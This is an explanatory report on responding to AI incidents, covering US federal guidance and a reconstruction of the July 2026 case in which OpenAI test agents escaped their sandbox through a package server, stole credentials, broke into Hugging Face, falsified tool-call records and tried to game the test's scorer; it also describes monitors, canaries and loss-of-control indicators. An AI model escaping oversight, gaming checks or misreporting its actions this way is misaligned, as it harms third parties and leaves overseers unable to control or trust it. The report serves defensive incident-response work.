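# Computational tools for responding to sudden AI incidents

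## AI emergencies and the stages of a response

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, or in which somebody attacks the AI system itself. Some incidents leave time for a slow inquiry, but others are emergencies, in which the damage is under way or close, nobody yet knows the cause, and the people in charge have hours or days to work out what is happening and stop it. Computer-security staff call this work incident response.

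In an AI emergency, responders have to stop software. They do this by reading logs, cancelling passwords, cutting network connections and switching off machines. Each of these works only if somebody put the means in place beforehand. For example, responders can't consult logs from before the incident if the company wasn't keeping them.

### The parts of an AI system

The core of an AI system is a model, a program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, and the final numbers are the model's weights. The weights are stored as files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. After an accident, investigators can use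 a checkpoint to examine the model as it was when the copy was saved, and the developer can go back to that version.

A chatbot takes in and produces text. A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to software tools that let it carry out tasks by itself, such as opening files, running programs, sending messages and placing orders. The connecting software, called the harness, determines what the agent can reach. To enter an account or service, the agent also needs a credential, which is a password, digital key or anything else a computer accepts as proof of permission. Responders can therefore interrupt a runaway agent at several places: the machine that runs the model, the harness and the credentials. These often belong to different companies.

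### Attacks, malfunctions and control incidents

At a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed two categories of incident in *AI Incident Management*. In an attack on an AI system, someone without lawful authority endangers the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by stealing a copy of a model's weights. The second category, misuse and malfunction, covers harm that occurs without a breach of the system's security, such as when a chatbot encourages a user's delusions.

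Five months later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defined a narrower kind of event, the "SI control incident", in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The NSA gathers signals intelligence and protects military networks, and CISA helps to protect civilian ones. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the new name for AI that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

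A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or maintain human oversight. These limits may be explicit or implicit, so an agent can breach one that nobody wrote down. The definition doesn't require harm to outsiders, so it includes an agent that breaks out of its test environment and touches nothing else. In the best-known case, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The categories can overlap, since this was a control incident for OpenAI and a break-in for Hugging Face.

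The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An example would be a test machine left connected to the internet by mistake, even if the agent on it never used the connection.

### How a control incident differs from an ordinary cyber incident

American law defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate the law or security rules. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition and adds seven examples, including ransomware and phishing, all of which describe something an attacker does.

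NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish control incidents as those in which the AI system is the source of the trouble. They point out that the harm may lie outside computer security. For example, an agent could move machinery, make a payment or contact strangers without permission. Responders may have no intruder to find, because the agent was already using an account and credentials that its operator gave it.

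Speed is another difference. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, participants in the May workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. If so, operators must make some decisions in advance and have software carry them out. The three agencies therefore ask developers for a written policy that sets responses to defined scenarios, and for infrastructure that enforces it automatically.

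AI models are harder to contain because their weights are files that can be copied and run in several places at once. The agencies tell developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored. According to ExecutiveGov's summary of the workshop, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, isolating one machine may not stop even a single agent, because the agent has access to many tools and connected services.

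Finally, an AI system's behaviour is hard to reproduce. Investigators can usually rerun ordinary malicious software in a laboratory to see what it does. According to ExecutiveGov, however, an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so a second run may not show the fault. Investigators therefore have to rely more on records from the original event.

The claims about speed and containment come from the experience and judgement of workshop participants, not from measurement. Computer worms have copied themselves at machine speed for decades, but a worm typically repeats a fixed routine, which defenders can describe once and then block everywhere. An agent can try another route when the first one closes. The agencies advise developers to design their security on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". In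 its report on the workshop, quoted by MeriTalk, NIST says that the traditional response cycle "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply it to AI. That cautious wording seems about right, because most of the cycle still applies, but organisations can no longer assume that a person will be there in time to make each decision.

### The five stages

The cycle is much older than AI agents. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces NIST's guidance back to 1991. By 2012 the agency's handbook, Special Publication 800-61, described a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards, which fed into the next round of preparation.

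In April 2025, Nelson and colleagues replaced the circle with a six-function model in the handbook's third revision, SP 800-61r3. They explain that when NIST drew the old model, incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and a separate team usually dealt with one in a day or two. Now incidents are frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months, so an organisation that waits until the end to review what happened learns its lessons too late. In the new model, three functions (govern, identify, protect) are ongoing work that also prepares for incidents, and the other three (detect, respond, recover) are the response itself. Lessons can feed into all six at any time.

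The 2025 revision also dropped detailed instructions, because techniques change too often and vary too much for one fixed document. That is sensible for a general handbook, but others must then write the instructions for each new technology. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued at the May workshop that every phase needs rethinking when the target is a model, a training pipeline or an autonomous agent, according to the abstract NIST (2026) published.

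The *Key Practices* fill part of that gap. They combine the ongoing work into a single stage, "prepare", and make reporting a separate stage, whereas SP 800-61r3 treated it as one task within the response.

| Stage | The ten key practices, in brief |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical limits on what agents can reach and do. 2. Staff readiness: severity criteria, drills, outside auditors |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity. 4. Testing and protecting the monitors |
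| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence. 6. Limiting the activity and shutting it down |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before agents run again |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties. 9. Notifying government. 10. Informing the public |

The stages do not always follow the order in the table. Reporting continues throughout an incident, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out, because a company whose systems an agent has entered needs to know during the response, not after the restart. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting from information sharing, which are often confused. An incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Information sharing is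 a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to prevent future events.

### Who holds which lever

No single party can carry out a whole response. The developer can do the most because it has the weights and the training records, and it can halt every copy of the model that runs on its own servers. But it cannot halt copies that other people run from stolen or publicly released weights.

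A business that builds its agent on another company's model can disconnect the agent, cancel its credentials and go back to doing the work by hand, all without asking the model's developer. But it usually cannot see what happened inside the model, so it depends on the developer's records for that part of the investigation.

The compute provider, the company that owns or rents out the data centres on which models run, can switch off machines. It may also notice trouble early. Nelson and colleagues observe that a service provider can compare events across its customers, and so may detect malicious activity before any one of them does. Its contracts with customers determine how it may respond. They advise customers to settle beforehand what a provider may decide alone, such as immediately deactivating a service to contain an incident. Without such a clause, the provider's engineers could have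 to seek legal advice while the agent is still running.

An affected outsider, such as a company whose website an agent has entered, can block traffic, close accounts and preserve its own logs. It cannot stop the agent at the source, and it may not know whose agent it is.

The *Key Practices* treats government mainly as a recipient of information. Developers must send CISA any cybersecurity reports the law requires, and the agencies invite them to send details of control incidents and near-misses to NIST and NSA. Because the document is voluntary, it cannot give an agency the power to order a shutdown. The division of labour among the private parties is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, still lists coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users among the topics for future work.

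### From the Action Plan to the Key Practices

The federal effort dates to the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine in the public and private sectors. It assigned NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response frameworks, best practices and the "technical capabilities (e.g., fly-away kits)" of response teams (quoted in Raunak and Cihon).

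A fly-away kit is a portable set of equipment that a team takes to the site of an incident. In ordinary cyber work, it holds equipment such as laptops, storage drives and devices that record network traffic. The plan mentions the kits only in that parenthesis and does not specify what an AI kit would contain. The largest models do not run on a laptop, so a useful kit would presumably have to include prearranged access to much bigger machines.

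NIST began with the workshop in May, attended by more than 400 participants, and published the *Key Practices* with NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026. The *Key Practices* cover procedure, so the kits remain a separate task. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) called the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance for the closed environments where developers test models.

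The practices are mainly for the small number of organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as focusing especially on unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards". This focus makes sense because a developer may turn off some of a model's protections to test the worst it can do. The agencies add that the practices may also apply to deployers, and NSA (2026) went further in its own announcement, urging all organisations that use such systems to adopt them.

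Adoption is voluntary, and the agencies do not offer the text as legal guidance. The National Law Review article nevertheless predicts that it will become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. This is plausible, since a court deciding what a careful developer would have done will find few other official texts. Parts of the document are unfinished. For instance, the agencies ask developers to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores among the areas for future work.

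### What counts as "instructed"

The document's most disputable choice is a footnote's definition of "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides commands in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the agent carries them out. The agencies count the resulting actions as instructed, and they treat backdoors deliberately built into a model the same way, so neither counts as the primary cause of a control incident.

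Developers have good reason to leave prompt injections out of their reports of control incidents. A prompt injection has a human author, and Raunak and Cihon had already classed it among the attacks on AI systems, for which cybersecurity handbooks offer at least a starting point. Without such cases, the reports will cover only whether the agent departed from its mandate without anybody telling it to. If it did, the developer has to examine the model and its training, whereas a developer who finds a hidden command has to look for an attacker.

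When an agent is copying files it has no reason to copy, nobody knows in the first hour whether the cause is a hidden command or the agent itself. The operator has to cancel the same credentials either way, and will learn the cause only by reading the records afterwards. The agencies have not been consistent on this point. NSA described control incidents as actions "outside of the user's intent", which covers most prompt injections. The footnote works well enough as a rule for sorting cases after an investigation, but a company that used it to trigger its emergency plan would lose time on a question it could not yet answer.

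TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, also objects to the footnote, but its larger complaint is about the guidance's audience. According to the writer, about half of the incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party, and none of those outsiders was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Mitiga has a commercial interest in outsiders worrying about such incidents, and the criticism is a little unfair, since the agencies do ask developers to open a channel for third-party reports and to notify those whose systems an agent has compromised. But these requests are addressed to developers, and for now an outsider that finds someone else's agent in its systems has to rely on handbooks for ordinary attacks. NIST plans to revise SP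 800-61, and according to MeriTalk it is considering two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and a possible second on harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

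## How the 2026 incidents were found and handled

Hugging Face and OpenAI both published detailed timelines of the July 2026 break-in, so outsiders can follow the response almost hour by hour.

In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI says it was testing how well its models could attack software. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model never meant for release. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to produce a working attack on it. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, and switched off some of the models' safeguards. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them a package server, a machine holding copies of public software. Agents misused that server at every stage of the incident, first to leave messages for one another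 and then to reach the internet. All times below are in UTC.

### Warnings in May and June

The first message appeared on the package server on 12 May, when an agent asked whether any other agent had a file it was missing. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. Also on 26 May, other agents got online by a different route and used exposed login tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July break-in, but its agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

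On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders correctly worked out that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

It ran for another week, until the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server late on 4 July. Staff who came to repair the server on 5 July found an account nobody had authorised and other signs of a takeover. They opened a security incident, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after they opened the incident. The same day OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Testing resumed on 7 July, and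 at 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

The responders of 5 and 6 July worked quickly and thoroughly by the standards of ordinary computer security, but they treated the episode as a server fault. They repaired the server and let the same kind of agent back onto it. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the messages at the time, although the responders of 27 June had already described the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

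### The weekend of 11 July

On 10 July an agent found the login tokens of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, the agents first obtained internal credentials from one of Hugging Face's production machines, and by 16:07 they were running their own commands on its systems. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and copied four private code repositories.

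Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in. The company does not give the hour. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of a longer report that Hugging Face issued on 27 July, puts the intruder's last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Detection therefore came at most 58 hours after the first leak of credentials. That fits the longer report's phrase "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure", which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

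Hugging Face could have noticed the attack sooner. According to noze, several of its security tools produced signals at the time, but nobody raised their priority or connected them soon enough. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem.

It is hard to say how much damage the network cut prevented. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the agents' activity peaked on 11 July and that many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face's own reconstruction shows the same decline, from 7,677 actions on Saturday 11 July to 3,892 on Sunday and 1,130 on Monday. So the attack was already fading when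 Hugging Face cut it off. But the agents still running had copied the company's source code early that Monday, and nobody at OpenAI yet knew about the attack.

### An attack without an author

Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July. By then it had fixed the flaws the intruder had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and begun replacing others as a precaution. It had also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer data, but it advised users to replace their access tokens.

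The company's investigators had already learned a lot about the attack by using an AI model to analyze more than 17,000 logged events. They could tell that the intruder was a swarm of AI agents, but not which model powered it. They considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and a freely downloadable one.

For at least four days, Hugging Face and the police had evidence of a serious crime and no suspect. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company, and asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the US computer-crime law. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent", but only after OpenAI had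 come forward. Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did on its systems, but OpenAI had the instructions the agents had received, which matter most for judging intent.

### Two investigations of one incident

OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. Neither company suspected that OpenAI was the source. The date comes from OpenAI's report; the programmer Simon Willison dates the contact to 16 July in his summary.

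The alert that led to the answer came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July and was about a separate problem, agents breaking further into OpenAI's own research network. The agents, some of which ran on another unreleased model, had regained administrator rights with keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the roughly five and a half hours between the alert and that response, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took control of one of the machines that ran the package server.

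In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six processes that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also examined files from an outside storage account where the agents had been keeping stolen material. Some files contained Hugging Face credentials, which OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke.

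Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of its own break-in. It had also found the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI read the public disclosure of 16 July but asked only about its own data and did not make the connection. The companies made it later by comparing specific credentials, machine names and accounts. They might have done so days earlier if Hugging Face had been able to send these details somewhere for AI developers to check against their own systems. OpenAI would also have had to check, and on 17 July it had no particular reason to suspect itself, except perhaps the server takeover it had cleaned up twelve days earlier.

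OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, one day after discovering the connection. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models were being tested for research at the time.

### Shutting down the test, then the models

OpenAI's responders stopped the test runs on 19 July. On 20 July they blocked ExploitGym from starting, cut off outbound network access for the whole research environment it ran in, and removed the package server from that environment. These measures restricted any agent there, whichever model powered it.

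The models took longer to shut down. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family and locked away its weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family that the earlier shutdown had missed. This copy had been running with little traffic, and nobody has reported that it did any harm in the meantime. OpenAI took more than a week to find every running copy of a model that only a small number of its staff used, even though it owned the machines and had the whole company working on the response.

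### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. METR had sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and a copy of the message board.

According to their figures, roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Neither OpenAI nor METR says the agents were trying to do damage. Adrien Carreira, an engineer at Hugging Face, had also told Fortune (2026)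 in July that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

METR's investigation provides much weaker evidence about OpenAI's response than about the agents. Its terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, although METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits worth about $400,000 for its experiments. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings for OpenAI, but OpenAI had retained it to assist its lawyers. The public therefore has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what happened inside the company on 27 June and 19 July.

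Hugging Face's timeline is a partial check on the rest. The two companies agree on the days but not always on the hours. Hugging Face's version, according to noze, has agents running commands with full privileges on a third party's machine from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI dates the first code there to 08:30. Differences of a few hours don't affect a lag of nine days, but they would matter for a response measured in minutes.

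The damage at Hugging Face was limited. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets connected with the tests they were taking, according to a statement quoted by Schneier.

### How long each step took

Several breaches occurred that summer, each with its own response. The table counts time from the start of each breach. "Unknown" means that neither OpenAI's report nor Hugging Face's disclosure gives a date. OpenAI may have mentioned some breaches before its full report, for example in its talk at the Black Hat security conference. For those breaches, the table uses the date of the full report as the upper limit.

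| Breach and start | Detection | Containment | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet and use others' Hugging Face accounts, 26 May | About the same time, by an OpenAI team | Unknown | Unknown | By 26 August: 92 days at most |
| Takeover of OpenAI's package server, 26 June | Alert after 1 day; takeover recognised after 9 | 5 July: 9 days. Agents were out again on 8 July | JFrog, as maker of the software, 6 July: 10 days | By 26 August: 61 days at most |
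| Agents use an outside storage account, 9 July | By 20 July: 11 days at most | Removal of files began 19–20 July; end unknown | Unknown | By 26 August: 48 days at most |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July: Hugging Face's response | By 13 July: under 2½ days | 13 July: under 2½ days | Users, 16 July: 5 days | 16 July: 5 days |
| The same break-in: OpenAI's response | 20 July: 9 days | Test runs, from 19 July: 8 days. Last known copy of the model, 29 July: 18 days | Hugging Face, 20 July: 9 days | 21 July: 10 days |
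| Takeover in OpenAI's research network, 19 July | Same day | Began 5½ hours after the alert | OpenAI itself | By 26 August: 38 days at most |

In the May and June cases, OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong within about a day, but there were long delays before anyone decided it was serious. Hugging Face had a milder version of this problem, as nobody connected the signals during the weekend. Once people decided they had an emergency, they acted within hours. OpenAI rebuilt its server in under six hours on 5 July and began stopping runs in under six hours on 19 July.

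OpenAI has since installed monitoring of the models' written reasoning, which it claims would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. An alert did reach the responders on 27 June, and they let the test continue even though they understood much of what they were looking at. Better monitoring would not have changed that decision unless a rule had required them to stop.

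Hugging Face took less than a third as long as OpenAI to recognise the break-in, probably partly because an intruder in a production system is clearly unwelcome. OpenAI had told its agents to attack software, so hostile activity on its research network could easily look like the test working as planned. Developers who run such tests can't rely on the usual signs of an attack and need a way to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones.

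OpenAI notified JFrog and Hugging Face, the only two outside companies with a recorded date of notice, within about a day of finding the problem that involved each. It also needed help from both, because JFrog had to repair its software and Hugging Face had to cancel credentials. There is no published date of notice for the owners of the storage account and the other accounts that agents borrowed, who could offer less help. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a rule setting a deadline for notice would protect outsiders whether or not the developer needed their help.

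### Incidents that leave no record

These rows aren't representative of AI incidents in general, because they cover one company's agents over one summer. Most of the breaches went through the same package server, so they are closer to one long incident than to five independent ones. The rows also can't be used to rank AI companies by speed of response, because a company that published nothing would have no lags to count and would look better than OpenAI.

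The table is also biased towards short delays in detection and disclosure, because incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed have no date to record. OpenAI's admission of 21 July followed a public report by the victim, and the case does not show whether or when the company would have disclosed the incident if the agents had stayed inside its own network.

The Decoder reports that METR has collected a larger sample of 44 incidents, in which leading developers' agents faked results, escaped from their tests or worked against what their users wanted. The sample is enough to show that the Hugging Face case was not isolated, but not to calculate how often such incidents happen, because nobody outside the companies knows how many agents they run. OpenAI launched tens of thousands in the July experiments alone, and the 1,200 that found the message board were a small minority.

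METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. These researchers currently need an invitation from the developer. METR acknowledges in a footnote to its report that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, although it stands by its conclusions.

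## Detecting an incident and preserving the evidence

An agent leaves traces in several places at once. When it downloads a file from another company's server, the model's output records the decision, the harness passes on the command, a machine runs it, the network carries the traffic, and the other company's server logs the visit. Different organisations may hold these records, and investigators usually need several of them to work out what happened.

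| Place | What it records | Who usually holds it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Output and, in many systems, written reasoning | The developer; a business that rents the model may see only the output | Aims the model doesn't write down; whether a command really worked |
| Harness | Tool calls, their results, and calls it refused | Whoever runs the agent | Programs that keep running after a call; results an agent has falsified |
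| Host machine | Programs started, files changed, accounts created | The developer or compute provider | The reason for any of it; records that an agent with administrator rights has erased |
| Network | Time, destination and volume of connections | The developer, business or provider that runs the network | The contents of encrypted traffic; misuse of a permitted route |
| Identity and access | Logins, access tokens, permissions and requests | The service the agent used, often an outsider | The real user of a borrowed account; whatever the agent did elsewhere |

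Written reasoning is currently the best evidence of what an agent is trying to do. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts from the July break-in and found no sign that agents had planned to doctor their reasoning to fool the test's scorer, although at least a fifth of them wanted to falsify the record of their actions. METR isn't sure why they left the reasoning alone, but suggests they may not have cared who read it because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning. If so, reasoning could become less reliable evidence once a developer starts rewarding models for its content.

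Participants in NIST's May workshop asked for more "reasoning-layer telemetry". According to ExecutiveGov, they warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, machines and accounts may not capture a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) points out that if an organisation can't see why a system acted, it may not know how far the problem extends, and may then suspend far more than it needs to.

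The harness log was sometimes wrong in July, although it seems more reliable than reasoning because it lists actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which agents had falsified tool calls. One showed a harmless command that the machine had never run. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. A host log of the programs that ran would expose such a mismatch, unless the agent had also taken over the host. According to OpenAI, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on 9 July.

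Network records are useful for finding out that something is wrong. The 27 June alert came from a tool that detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network for open connections. But the package server was a permitted destination, so a list of destinations alone could not distinguish an agent installing software from one leaving messages.

The federal *Key Practices* lists the model, harness, host and network as layers to monitor, but not identity. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga objects that deployed agents act through accounts and access tokens, and that the logs of the systems receiving those requests are "independent evidence that agents don't write". The criticism is right about evidence, though the omission is understandable in a document for developers, whose test agents aren't supposed to have outside accounts. In July, the agents used other people's accounts anyway, and stolen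 credentials helped to connect the two companies' investigations. A victim's own access logs may be the only record that an agent could not have altered from inside its test environment.

### Signs of a loss of control

Monitors also need a list of behaviours to look for. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results. An "indicator" is a behaviour that might signal this state, and an "indication" is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. They propose seven indicators:

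- scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply
- manipulating vulnerable users or human operators
- deceiving people by misstatement or omission
- acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- acquiring resources or permissions without authorisation
- competently pursuing a goal nobody intended, after training that seemed to succeed
- drifting gradually away from intended behaviour during use.

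These behaviours appear in different records. A stolen credential shows up in access logs within seconds, whereas detecting drift requires records of earlier behaviour for comparison. Scheming is the hardest to establish because the same download can be part of a plan or a clumsy attempt at the assigned task, and investigators need the AI's reasoning to tell which.

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors combine the indicators with warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. At level 2, it appears in isolated incidents in deployed systems, or in several research findings that agree. Level 3 means a consistent pattern across several incidents in deployed systems. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, measurable harm, strategic concealment and at least three indicators in a single case. At level 5, the controls have failed and corrections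 no longer work.

The July break-in is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which points to level 1. But the agents took credentials, labelled malicious changes as routine diagnostics and harmed another company, which is closer to level 4. The scale dates from February 2026 and seems to be based on the assumption that problems in a test won't affect anything outside it. Its levels also describe the general state of AI systems, so staff looking at a single alarm will find the seven indicators more useful than the levels.

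### Canaries, identifiers and outside reports

A canary raises fewer false alarms than most monitors because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch it. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies suggest placing canaries where they will reveal agents that have exceeded their intended access. If there had been a canary among the secrets that agents read on 19 July, connected to an alarm outside OpenAI's research network, the responders would probably have learned that they had less time than they thought.

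A canary raises an alarm only if an agent touches it, so it does not detect damage elsewhere. An agent that recognises the canary can also avoid it. In a hacking test, where stealing a planted file may be the assigned task, the canary has to be outside the permitted target.

Monitors also need protection. According to National Law Review, the agencies advise developers to stage attacks on their own monitors and to treat a model's output as a possible attack on the software reading it. They also want shutdown policies to cover monitors that fail or show signs of tampering. This makes sense because an operator whose monitor stops reporting can't tell whether it has a technical fault or an agent has disabled it.

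An agent identifier is a label or credential that belongs to only one agent. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the package server, so the credential could not show which agent had made a request. Responders removed it from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. TechRadar's contributor recommends giving every agent its own short-lived credential, with narrow permissions that the operator can revoke. This helps identify an agent that uses its own credential, but an agent that logs in with a stolen token appears in the victim's records as the token's owner.

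Outsiders may notice what all these monitors miss, so the agencies ask developers to open a channel for their reports. Developers could not rely on the agents in July to raise the alarm themselves. METR found between three and six that briefly considered alerting a human about what was going on, but none that did. Outsiders, however, can only report what they recognise. According to TechRadar, Anthropic said that one of its models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and that the tip went undetected for 72 days. The police presumably had no reason to connect it with an AI developer.

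### From an action to an agent, a model and an operator

Tracing usually starts from the victim's side. Suppose a company finds a malicious file on its server. The server's access log shows the time of the upload, the source address and the account used. If the address belongs to an AI developer or compute provider, that organisation can look for the same connection in its network log and find the machine behind it. The harness log for that machine shows which agent run was responsible, and the run's settings show the model, checkpoint, instructions and team that started the run.

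Investigators often can't trace an attack beyond its source address, because agents can act through other people's machines. In a passage quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face says it recovered its list of about 17,600 actions from the agent's logs on an outside code sandbox, a rented machine for running programs. It matched the actions with its own platform logs and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The agents had encrypted most of the files and commands they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most of these with freely downloadable AI models. Identifying the models behind the agents still required OpenAI's records. METR later used those records to attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the unreleased research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

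Even fully tracing an action to one agent may not show where it originated. On the message board, one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed its assignments on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. An investigator who stopped at the agent that uploaded a file would miss the agent that had asked for it. Logs therefore need to record messages between agents as well as each agent's own actions.

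### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose a developer runs 1,000,000 agents a day and 10 of those runs become real incidents. Suppose also that its monitor catches 99% of incidents and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs.

- True alerts: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true: 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9 ≈ 1%

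Staff would have to review about a hundred alerts to find one incident. Suppose the developer sends every alert to an independent recheck that confirms 90% of real incidents and 1% of false alerts.

- True alerts that remain: 9.9 × 0.90 ≈ 8.9
- False alerts that remain: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
- Share of alerts that are true: 8.9 ÷ 18.9 ≈ 47%

The staff now have 19 alerts a day to examine instead of 1,010, and nearly half are real. But adding the recheck raises the number of missed incidents from one every ten days to about eleven every ten days. The developer should therefore keep the dismissed alerts and have people examine a sample of them.

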